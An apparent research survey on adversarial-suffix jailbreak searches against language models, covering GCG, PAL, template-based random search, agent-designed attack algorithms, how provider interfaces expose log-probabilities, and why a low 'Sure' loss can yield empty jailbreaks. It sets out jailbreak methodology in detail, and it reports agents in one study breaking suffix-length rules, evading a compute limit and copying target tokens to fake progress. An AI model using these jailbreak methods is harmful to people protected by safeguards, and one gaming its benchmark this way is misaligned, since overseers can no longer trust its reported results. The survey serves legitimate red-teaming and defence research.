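Hayase and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct with 574 harmful strings from AdvBench, which the model had to output exactly. They succeeded on 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each, and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents. The method needed the target's own scores to work well. When they optimized suffixes on Vicuna 13B alone, the suffixes never produced the required string on the target, Vicuna 7B. When they used the 13B model only to filter candidates and made the final choice using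 the 7B model's scores, the success rate was 38.8%.

PAL, by Sitawarin and colleagues, computes gradients on a proxy model, Vicuna 7B, and uses them to draw 128 candidates. It scores these on Vicuna and keeps the best 32, then uses the target model's scores to choose one. To save queries, it drops a candidate as soon as the target model's output departs from the target phrase, if another candidate has matched more of the phrase.

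The researchers allowed PAL up to 25,000 queries for each of 50 AdvBench requests, and two of them read and labelled the replies. PAL succeeded on 48% of requests to Llama 2 7B. A version with random changes and no proxy succeeded on 26%, so using the proxy led to 11 more successes. The researchers also tried training the proxy on the target's replies to make the two models more alike. The success rate rose from 78% to 84% on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 70% to 74% on another, but fell from 48% to 42% on Llama 2. Each difference is only two or three requests, too few to tell whether the training helped. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that OpenAI later changed the interface feature used by both PAL and the method from Hayase and colleagues, and that the attacks stopped working on OpenAI's models.

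A language model can also write the proposals. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), an attacker model writes several readable prompts and the program ranks them by target loss. A second model compares the prompts and explains why the better ones might have scored better, and a third uses the explanation to revise the attacker's instructions. The program keeps a buffer of the best instructions and returns to an older set if the revisions bring no improvement. Judge-guided rewriting works in much the same way but ranks prompts by the replies they get. Prompts that Sabbaghi and colleagues developed with their method on other models worked on 56% of requests to OpenAI's o1-preview.

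### Which prompt to continue from

All these programs favor the prompt with the best score, but that prompt may not be the best one to develop further or submit. For example, Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on four open models and tested it on other models during the run. Success against the other models rose during the first half of the run but began to fall in the second, even though the loss on the four open models was still decreasing.

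RAILS records every suffix it scores, several hundred thousand in a full run, and picks 100 of them at the end. Half are the suffixes with the lowest losses. The other half are the best suffixes from randomly chosen steps, because the lowest-loss suffixes are often near-copies of one another. A classifier then checks the source model's replies to all 100, and up to 20 successful suffixes go on to the final test. With this selection and the modified loss, the success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 42% to 80%, and it was still 78% when only one suffix was tested.

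Most of that gain therefore came from using a classifier on real replies to choose among suffixes the search had already found. Nurlanov and colleagues report a best result of 90.2% on Llama 2, against 43.9% for GCG, but GCG had no such selection, so the two figures are a poor guide to which method searches better.

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, split GCG's usual single run of 500 steps into several shorter runs. They made ten separate runs of 30 steps, chose four of the resulting suffixes, and continued each for 50 more steps, which also comes to 500. They optimized on 20 HarmBench requests and tested on 200. GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, and its average rate on seven other models rose from 52.5% to 69.7%.

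Xiao and colleagues also changed how the program chose between suffixes. An average loss over 20 requests can improve because the loss falls on easy requests, even if the hard ones still fail. They therefore judged suffixes by how many requests had reached a low loss and by the average loss on the hardest ones. As with RAILS, the choice of the final suffix mattered a great deal. The success rate was 55.0% when they used these measures only to choose which suffixes to continue, and 65.2% when they used them only to choose the final suffix.

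### How much the starting text contributes

A good starting suffix can make the search much shorter. Besides their template, Andriushchenko and colleagues used self-transfer, which starts the search for a harder request with a suffix that worked on an easier one. The model in the detective example might give away the ending of a century-old novel more readily than that of a new one, so the search for the new novel would start with a suffix found on the old one.

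Each stage was tested on 50 AdvBench requests, and an attempt counted as a success only if GPT-4, as the judge, scored the reply 10 out of 10.

| Model | Template alone | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed | not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | no separate figure | 96% |
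| GPT-4o, with its own template | 72% | no separate figure | 100% |

The text of the paper gives 48% instead of 50% for the middle figure on Llama 2, a difference of one request. The models are old (Llama 2 and the tested version of GPT-4 Turbo date from 2023), so the success rates are not estimates for current systems. The comparison between columns is more informative. The search added nothing on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the template was enough, but it accounted for every success on Llama 3, where the template alone scored 0%.

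Even with a success rate of 0%, the template may have helped the search by raising the probability of "Sure" from practically zero to merely low. PAL's random search, which had no such template, succeeded on 26% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 50% for Andriushchenko and colleagues. The template may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies used different judges, query limits and scores. The template's effect is clearer on GPT-4o, where the standard template had a success rate of 0% and adding random search barely helped, but a template written for that model reached 72% before any search.

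Random search can fail when it starts from the wrong template, as it did with R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. With the standard template, the success rate was 8%, and random search with self-transfer raised it only to 12%. A template with a different structure reached 90% by itself and 100% with random search. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the difference to R2D2 having learned to refuse one layout, a request followed by an adversarial suffix.

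With self-transfer, the search for each request builds on earlier searches, so a 100% success rate does not mean that 50 independent searches succeeded. The result suggests that a good suffix exploits a weakness of the model more than a feature of the request. Most requests to Llama 3 took fewer than 200 iterations with self-transfer.

Hayase and colleagues measured how the initial prompt affects the search. They filled it with copies of the string they wanted the model to output. Because models tend to continue repetitions, 161 of the 574 strings (28%) appeared without any search. The search then found prompts that produced roughly 330 of the remaining 413. When they reran the first 20 strings from random text, they succeeded on only 2, so the search needed a good start at that budget. They contrast this with attacks on image classifiers, where a different random start usually changes the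 success rate by only a few points.

The choice between one meaningless start and another seems to matter less. *TAO-Attack* (2026) compares three starting suffixes, each made of a repeated punctuation mark. Across these starts, an improved form of GCG succeeded 60% to 65% of the time, and the paper's new method 90% to 100%. All six rates are multiples of five, which would fit a test set of only 20 requests, so the differences between starts could be chance. A start helps when it carries information about the model or the target. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) lists several studies in which GCG's speed and success depended heavily on the start. To attack a model that has had safety training, it works through copies of the model saved during that training, using the suffix that works on one copy as the start for the next.

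### Search algorithms designed by AI agents

People designed all the search methods above. In *Claudini*, AI agents designed new ones. The researchers gave an agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, the code of 33 published methods, their results, and a script that tested any new method on a fixed amount of compute. The agent read the results, wrote a new search algorithm, submitted it, looked at the loss it achieved, and started again. This is the same propose-score-keep loop, except that the agent proposed whole algorithms instead of token replacements and never wrote an adversarial suffix itself.

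One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The target phrase was a verdict of "safe". The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful query, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published method succeeded on 48% of these. Two independent runs of the agent produced methods that succeeded on 75% and 80%.

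The published methods fell short on new queries. The best of them reached a loss of 0.02 on the query used for development but 0.91 on the new ones. The agent's best method had a higher loss on the development query, 0.13, but a much lower loss on the new ones, 0.23.

In the random-token benchmark, the researchers compared the agent with Optuna, a standard program for tuning a method's settings. Optuna ran 100 trials for each of 25 published methods. The table shows the average loss on target sequences that the agent had not seen. I-GCG is a published refinement of GCG, and v82 is the agent's 82nd version.

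| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Average over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned by Optuna | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned by Optuna | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.51 |
| Agent's v82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |

The agent's method has the best average, but mainly because of a few very low losses, such as the one on Qwen. On Llama 2 it did slightly worse than plain GCG. The averages also favour the agent a little, because the agent developed its methods on three of the five models, while Optuna tuned on Qwen alone.

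A stronger result came from a task the agent had not worked on. The attacker had to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, output the word "Hacked" instead of following a user's harmless instruction. Over 50 instructions, v82 succeeded every time, while the best method tuned by Optuna succeeded 82% of the time. Like GCG, v82 needs the model's gradients, so an attacker could not run it directly on a model available only through an interface.

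Most of the agents' progress came from combining published ideas. The ancestor of v82 combined two methods. One treats each token as an adjustable blend of many tokens and gradually forces the blend back to a single token, and the other rescales gradients inside the network. In the safeguard experiment, one run combined TAO-Attack's way of ranking candidates with a method that carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps. Most versions changed only settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to restart progress when the search stalled. For example, one version replaced some tokens at random if the loss had not improved for a while.

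The agents depended heavily on the library. Opus 4.6's best loss on Qwen during development was 0.12 when it had all 33 methods and 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. GPT-5.5's loss rose from 1.06 with the library to 6.03 without it. In the run with only GCG, Opus 4.6 found a published proxy method online and downloaded a small model to use as the proxy.

Agents also found ways to lower the loss without improving the search. Late in one safeguard run, Claude made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried many random seeds, and started each run from the best suffix of the previous one. Reusing a suffix this way resembles Andriushchenko and colleagues' self-transfer, but here it got around the compute limit, and the gains did not carry over to new queries. GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could copy the target tokens into the starting text, much as Hayase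 and colleagues had done on purpose. That version had a loss of 0.04 on new random targets for Qwen, lower than v82's, but it did worse on Meta-SecAlign-70B than the best method tuned by Optuna.

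## What real interfaces return: partial, noisy or missing probabilities

Every search described so far needs a score for each new prompt, but a company's interface may return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. These probabilities may also change from one call to the next, and many of the newest models return none.

### Truncated lists

Interfaces that return log-probabilities usually return them only for the *k* most likely tokens at each position of the reply. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, gives a maximum *k* of 20 and says that the list may be shorter than requested. Google's Gemini models have the same maximum, according to the documentation of LangChain, a software library for building applications with language models.

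A token outside the list can be at most as likely as the last token on it. It also has to fit into whatever probability the listed tokens leave over. If the last listed token has probability *p*ₖ and the whole list adds up to *S*, then:

P(missing token) ≤ the smaller of *p*ₖ and 1 − *S*

Suppose the model that will not reveal the endings of detective novels is asked "Who did it?", and the interface returns the five most likely first tokens: "Sorry" at 0.90, "I" at 0.05, "Unfortunately" at 0.02, "As" at 0.01 and "The" at 0.008. These add up to 0.988, leaving 0.012 for all other tokens. "Sure" is missing, so its probability is at most 0.008 and its log-probability at most −4.83, but the actual probability could be anywhere from just below 0.008 to one in a billion or less.

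A search makes no visible progress while its target token is off the list. If a new suffix raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.000001 to 0.005, the log-probability rises by 8.5, but the tester sees no change because the token is still below the 0.008 needed to appear on the list. A program that keeps only visible improvements would discard its best suffix so far. This is another reason a template can matter so much, since it may bring "Sure" onto the list before the search begins.

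The lowest probability on the list depends on how the model's probability is spread across tokens. If "Sorry" is nearly certain, the 20th token may have a probability of one in a million, and the list then includes openings that a tester would almost never see in sampled replies. If the probability is spread over many tokens, the cut-off is much higher, but the 21st token can never have a probability above 1/21, or 4.8%, because 20 others are at least as likely.

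Truncation leaves the log-odds of a refusal token fairly accurate. With "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" as the refusal tokens, the list above gives them a total probability of 0.92, and the unlisted tokens could add anything from 0 to 0.012, so the log-odds lie between 2.44 and 2.62. Truncation affects the KL divergence from the refusal distribution more, because calculating it requires both full distributions. A tester can merge all tokens that are not on both lists into a single "other" token, but merging can only lower the divergence. If a word missing from the refusal list jumps to 0.60, it would be merged into "other", even though this is exactly the kind of change the score should detect.

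These limits most affect the loss on a whole target phrase. To score "Sure, here is", the tester needs the probability of the comma after "Sure". If the model begins with "Sorry", the list of token probabilities for the second position covers tokens likely to follow "Sorry" instead, so a refusal yields only the first term of the loss.

Programs can also misread the output format. When the model writes a token outside the top 20, OpenAI returns the placeholder −9999.0 instead of the token's log-probability. Averaging that placeholder with the values of nine ordinary tokens would give a score of about −1,000. According to Google Cloud, Gemini's list of top candidates may omit the token the model chose. OpenAI also lists the tokens of ordinary replies and formal refusal messages separately, so a program that reads only the first list may miss the tokens that a refusal score depends on.

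### How OpenAI's interface changed

Until about September 2023, OpenAI's interface could return log-probabilities for tokens in the prompt as well as the reply. A tester could write the target phrase after the request and read its log-probability directly. Hayase and colleagues report that OpenAI then removed this feature, so they could compute the target loss only indirectly, at a cost that rose faster than the length of the phrase.

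OpenAI added top-*k* log-probabilities for replies to Chat Completions, its interface for chat models, on 15 December 2023 (*Changelog*, 2026). According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, a change OpenAI made in March 2024 stopped PAL and the attack by Hayase and colleagues. Hayase and colleagues, however, say that the hidden values were still obtainable in May 2024 but that the attack would cost significantly more. A study from early 2024 may therefore describe a kind of access that ended within weeks, and readers could not tell this from the changelog, which has no entry for the March change.

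Reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning (usually hidden from the user) before they reply, brought a larger change. In a forum thread called *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user wrote that no OpenAI reasoning model had offered log-probabilities since o1-preview, released in September 2024. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, let developers turn reasoning off, and users found that log-probabilities worked again with reasoning off.

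In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user tested four models with different settings. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternative tokens per position, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error whenever the user asked for two or more. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 now returned 20 but that GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The error messages included no reason, so users could not tell whether the cause was a fault or a policy.

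### What providers expose in late 2026

| Model and access | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | None with reasoning on; sources conflict for reasoning off |
| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | None, according to a user |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Available, with interruptions |
| Anthropic: Claude, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | None |
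| Open-weight model on the tester's own server | Reply tokens, and prompt tokens if the operator turns them on |

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove the log-probability settings from requests unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so they never return log-probabilities. The other three models offer it, which implies that log-probabilities work when reasoning is off. But the documentation for AI SDK, a third-party toolkit, lists log-probabilities as unsupported for GPT-6 and all later models. OpenAI's guide is the better authority because OpenAI controls the interface, but the guide doesn't explicitly say that the feature works.

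OpenAI also plans to shut down the older models that researchers studied, with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo ending on 23 October 2026 and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. After those dates, nobody will be able to repeat the published log-probability attacks on these models.

Google moved in the opposite direction for a time. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform, as a tool for debugging and building more reliable applications. Users describe uneven support before and after that announcement. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, a user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached a daily limit on such requests after three calls, far too few for any search. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, several users reported that the feature had stopped working overnight on the Gemini 2.5 series, and none had seen any notice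 of the change.

The same thing happened with the next generation. According to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned log-probabilities until they suddenly began returning an "unsupported feature" error. By August 2026, the user J_Kvt had tried two of Google's interfaces and got no log-probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. J_Kvt asked Google in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug or a decision. Google's newer Interactions API also seems to lack the necessary settings, according to a developer in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. These are individual reports about particular models, and none of them covers Gemini 4.

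Anthropic lets developers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's interface. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability settings as ignored, so a program that requests log-probabilities gets an ordinary reply without an error message. The page refers developers to Claude's own interface for some other missing features, but not for log-probabilities. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested six Claude models and classed them as returning text without log-probabilities. They attacked these models with methods that don't need log-probabilities, which matters for whether withholding them is a good defence.

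With open-weight models, access to log-probabilities depends on whoever runs the server. Text Generation Inference (TGI) is server software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. A forum answer in *Add scores output from TGI* explains that TGI can return log-probabilities for the reply, and also for the prompt if the operator starts the server with that option. Prompt log-probabilities allow direct scoring of a whole target phrase, as OpenAI's interface did before September 2023. TGI normally returns log-probabilities for only a chosen number of top tokens, not the full distribution. A hosting platform can restrict access further, and the user who received this answer, running TGI on Vertex AI, could not find a way to pass the request through the platform's interface.

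### Why hidden reasoning changes the score

Even if a reasoning model returned log-probabilities for its reply, they would be harder to use. The model writes its reasoning *r* first, and the probability of "Sure" then depends on what that reasoning contains. The overall probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P("Sure" | *x*) = Σ P(*r* | *x*) × P("Sure" | *x*, *r*)

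Suppose that in nine out of ten runs of the detective example, the model's reasoning concludes that the ending must be protected, and "Sure" then has a probability of 0.001. In the tenth run, the reasoning concludes that the novel is old enough to discuss, and "Sure" has a probability of 0.95. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.096, which is a log-probability of −2.34. But a single call would return either −6.91 or −0.05, depending on the reasoning sampled. If a tester compared two prompts with one call each, the difference in scores would mostly reflect this sampling rather than the prompts.

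### The same prompt, a different number

Interfaces that return log-probabilities can return different values for the same query. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent one query to GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 times and found that the log-probability of the first token varied. Their random search still worked on that model despite this variation.

Hayase and colleagues also repeated one query 1,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.068, equivalent to a change of about 7% in probability. The gap between their best and worst candidates was at least 3, which is a factor of 20 in probability and 44 times the standard deviation. Noise of this size will almost never make the worst candidate look like the best.

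Noise can reverse the ranking of two candidates with close scores. If each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.068, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.068 × √2, or 0.096. A prompt that is truly better by 0.1 would then score worse about 15% of the time. Averaging four scores per prompt halves the noise and cuts that figure to about 2%, but takes four times as many queries.

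Much of the variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it starts with the last two. Language models perform a huge number of additions, usually at much lower precision, and the small differences carry through to the logits.

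On one machine with the same software and inputs, the order of the additions can stay fixed. But a company's servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many people are using the service. The software may split up the sums differently for a large batch than for a small one, so other users' traffic can change the arithmetic even when the tester's prompt stays the same.

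Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this noise, because it arises before the software picks a token. It can therefore change a greedy reply. If "Sorry" and "Sure" are almost tied for the first token, a tiny shift in the logits determines which one is picked, and the rest of the reply depends on that token.

OpenAI offered a seed setting to make repeated requests return the same result, but promised only a "best effort". It also returned a fingerprint identifying its server configuration, so users could notice when a change on OpenAI's side might have affected their results. The company has since deprecated both. Anthropic ignores the seed setting in its OpenAI-compatible interface.

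### The luckiest candidate

Noise causes larger errors when a program picks the highest of many scores. Suppose 100 candidate suffixes each have a true log-probability of −3.00, and the interface adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.068. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The suffix the program picks will therefore appear to have a log-probability of about −2.83, and the apparent improvement of 0.17 comes entirely from noise.

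On the probability scale, "Sure" appears to have become about 19% more likely. The error grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 0.14 for the 32 that Hayase and colleagues sent to the target at each step to about 0.26 for 10,000.

This hardly matters early in a search, when candidates differ by 3 or more, but it matters near the end, when real improvements are small. A random search that stores the winning score compares every later suffix with a number that is too high. If that number is inflated by 0.17, the program will usually discard a new suffix that is truly better by 0.1. The search then appears to have reached a local optimum, when one lucky measurement is keeping it from accepting better suffixes.

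Scoring the winner again and using only the new value removes this bias, because the program did not select the new value for being high. The same applies to reported results, since the best log-probability from a long search overstates what the suffix will achieve the next time someone uses it.

### Estimating a probability by sampling

If the interface returns only text, a tester can still estimate the probability of a first token by sending the same prompt many times and counting. If "Sure" opens *m* of *N* replies, the estimate is *m*/*N*. For a true probability *p*, its standard error, which is the typical size of the error, is:

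√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

If the true probability that a reply begins with "Sure" is 0.02, an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of 0.014, or 70% of the true value. There is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 replies begins with "Sure", which makes the estimate zero and its logarithm undefined.

| True probability of "Sure" | Log-probability | Standard error with 100 samples | Chance of missing it in 100 samples | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
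|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.05 | practically zero | 5 |
| 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.014 | 13% | 149 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.003 | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.000001 | −13.8 | 0.0001 | 99.99% | about 3 million |

A search against a firm refusal often begins at the last row. Even if a change from there made "Sure" a hundred times as likely, the word would almost certainly not appear in 100 samples.

Comparing two prompts takes even more samples. If one prompt gives "Sure" a probability of 0.02 and another 0.04, the tester needs about 580 replies to each before the expected difference is twice its standard error. The interface that Hayase and colleagues measured had an error of 0.068 on the logarithmic scale. Matching that precision by sampling would take roughly 10,600 replies for a token whose probability is 0.02.

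The bias toward lucky candidates is also much stronger. If 100 prompts each have a true probability of 0.02 of producing a reply that begins with "Sure", and the tester samples each prompt 100 times, the luckiest will typically produce about six such replies, three times the expected two.

Sampling also works only if the interface draws from the model's whole distribution. Many interfaces have a top-p setting, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together make up a given share of the probability. Suppose top-p is 0.98 and the model gives "Sorry" 0.97, "I" 0.012 and "Sure" 0.01. The first two add up to 0.982, so the software leaves out "Sure", and it will never appear in any sample. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* wrote that OpenAI's interface had at one point rejected any top-p value other than 0.98 for such models. If that is right, a count of zero from those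 models could mean that "Sure" was moderately unlikely or practically impossible.

For reasoning models, sampling has one advantage over a single log-probability. Each reply comes with new reasoning, so the count averages over the different conclusions the model might reach.

The cost of sampling depends on how much the model writes before its first visible word. OpenAI's interface can return up to 128 replies to one request, but OpenAI charges for the tokens in all of them, including hidden reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $10 per million output tokens when OpenAI released it in September 2026. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each reply, 100 samples use at least 50,000 tokens, which cost at least $0.50 for a single prompt. Scoring 10,000 prompts that way, as many as Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed in one run of random search, would cost at least $5,000. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible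 interface returns only one reply per request, so 100 samples take 100 requests, each sending the whole prompt again. Some researchers avoid this cost by asking the target model which of two prompts it would be more likely to answer.

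## Does a good likelihood score mean the attack worked?

Even an exact log-probability for "Sure" only measures how likely the model is to begin its reply that way. To conclude that an attack will work, a tester has to assume that a higher score makes the compliant opening appear, that the rest of the reply follows from it, and that the reply gives the user what they asked for. Any of these can fail even if the other two hold.

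### What the score leaves out

For a prompt *x*, the probability of success is a sum over all the openings *o* that the model might write:

P(success | *x*) = Σ P(*o* | *x*) × P(real answer | *x*, *o*)

A likelihood score measures the first factor, usually for only one opening. The second factor is the follow-through rate, the share of replies with that opening that fulfil the request.

Suppose a tester tries two new rewordings on the model that will not reveal the endings of detective novels.

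| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of opening with "Sure" | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a real answer after "Sure" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a real answer after any other opening | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Probability of success | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.185 | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52 |

Prompt B gets the murderer's name almost three times as often as prompt A, but a search would keep A and discard B because the log-probability of "Sure" is −0.11 for A and −1.20 for B.

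Of 100 replies to prompt A, about 90 begin with "Sure", but 72 of those never name the murderer. Those 72 are false alarms. Of 100 replies to prompt B, 52 name the murderer, but 28 of those open with something other than "Sure", such as "The murderer is". Those 28 are missed successes, because the score gives no credit for them.

The score would rank prompts correctly if the follow-through rates stayed the same and were higher after "Sure" than after other openings. With prompt A's rates, for example, raising the probability of "Sure" by 10 percentage points adds 1.5 points to the success rate. Replacing one token may barely change the rates, but hundreds of replacements can change them a lot, and a search that scores only the opening will not detect this.

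### From a higher score to a compliant opening

Under greedy decoding, the model will write the whole target phrase if the summed target loss is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), because every token in the phrase must then have a probability above one half. Above 0.69 there is no guarantee, since a single improbable token can make the reply diverge from the phrase. Under sampling, a loss of 0.69 produces the phrase in only half of the replies.

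Searches often fail to produce a complete, faithful answer. Zhu and colleagues ran GCG for 1,000 steps on 50 AdvBench requests, using a 20-token suffix and the usual "Sure, here is" target. They sorted the failures into direct refusals, incomplete replies, and unfaithful replies, which were off topic, vague or unrealistic. An incomplete reply might repeat the request after "Sure, here is" and then stop.

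| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

The attack had similar success rates on Llama 2 and Gemma 2 but failed for different reasons. On Llama 2, the search usually failed to prevent a refusal. On Gemma 2, it prevented a direct refusal 96% of the time, but only about one reply in nine was a real answer.

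Doubling the suffix to 40 tokens gives the search more room to lower the loss. On Llama 2, direct refusals fell to 49.7% and the success rate doubled to 26.1%. On Gemma 2, the success rate fell slightly to 9.5%. A stronger search helps if the model won't write the opening, but it does little for a model that already writes the opening and then fails to answer.

### From the opening to the rest of the reply

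There is good reason to expect the opening of a reply to matter. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. They compared Llama 2 and Gemma models with their pretrained versions, which had no safety training, by measuring the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token distributions at every position in the same harmful answers. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

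A short refusal at the start of a reply is enough to make even a pretrained model look safe. The pretrained version of Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. Starting its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that to 2.1%. A model can therefore appear safe by learning a few opening words, and the safety-trained Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

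Qi and colleagues attribute this to how developers train models. People who write example replies don't usually begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model gets rewards for its own replies, and once nearly all of those start with a refusal, it rarely trains on text that follows a compliant opening.

Qi and colleagues tested what happens after such an opening by prefilling, which means writing the first tokens of the reply themselves and letting the model continue. They took these tokens from harmful answers that another model had written, and GPT-4 judged the results.

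| Tokens of a harmful answer already in place | Harmful replies, Llama 2 7B | Harmful replies after further training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

A prefilled opening makes a harmful continuation much more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Without prefilling, Llama 2 almost never gave a harmful reply, but prefilling five tokens made a large difference. The effect then levelled off, and even with 40 tokens prefilled, 43% of the replies were not harmful.

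The last column comes from a version the researchers trained to recover from a bad start. They built 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off within the first 100 tokens and a refusal follows, and mixed these with ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The follow-through rate then dropped below 5% at every depth they tested. GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, although this could also mean that the new training made the target phrase harder to reach.

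More recent training methods also affect tokens later in the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of preference training with the standard form. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 averaged 9.0 across three models with the staged form and 3.3 with the standard form. On a model trained in stages, the same probability of "Sure" would be a weaker sign that the attack worked.

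*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signals of harm become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. They are clearest at the marker that normally opens the model's turn, when researchers insert it partway through the reply, and much fainter at the reply's ordinary tokens. A model may therefore be able to detect a harmful reply long after the opening, even if it doesn't stop on its own.

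Zhu and colleagues tested directly whether a model goes on to answer after the target phrase. They prefilled "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request, so no search was needed to produce the phrase. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG, since many replies were still incomplete or unfaithful. A score based on "Sure, here is" measures only how likely the model is to announce an answer. Qi and colleagues had prefilled the start of an actual answer, which is a stronger push than an announcement.

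### Replies that comply only in form

A model can go along with a request and still give the user nothing of value. A model asked for the murderer's name might write "Sure, here is who did it: the culprit turns out to be the person you least expect". That reply contains the target phrase, stays on topic and doesn't refuse, but it doesn't name the murderer. Souly and colleagues call attacks that produce such replies empty jailbreaks.

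An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and printed the beginning of a reply that looked like a real answer. Souly and colleagues came across the problem when they tried to reproduce this result and found that most of the full replies were vague or incoherent.

Some jailbreaks may make a model less capable as well as more willing. An ordinary test cannot separate these effects, because a poor reply could come from either reduced ability or remaining reluctance. One study therefore tested 37 jailbreak methods on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so a jailbreak that worsens its replies has probably made the request harder to answer well. The methods that best prevented refusals in three safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers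 from Dolphin.

A second experiment applied the same methods to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and gave them to GPT-4o. Again, the methods that prevented the most refusals tended to lower GPT-4o's score. These results are weaker evidence about searches that add a suffix to a readable request, because only two of the 37 methods were versions of GCG and many of the others disguise the request with translation or unusual encodings, which can easily confuse a model. The two most effective methods overall have another model rewrite the request in ordinary language, so a loss of quality is common but not inevitable.

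### How closely the loss tracks success

The most direct evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who hand-labelled 800 replies from GCG attacks on the four models in the table of failures above and sorted the attacks by final target loss. Attacks with lower losses led to fewer direct refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful replies, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. Below a certain point, a lower loss changed the kind of failure more than the chance of success.

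How often a model followed a given opening with a real answer was a better guide to whether the attack worked. Zhu and colleagues measured this rate by prefilling various openings after a simple, manually written prompt. Across the four models and 50 requests, it correlated with the success rate of the finished attacks, even though the simple prompt would often not have produced the opening by itself.

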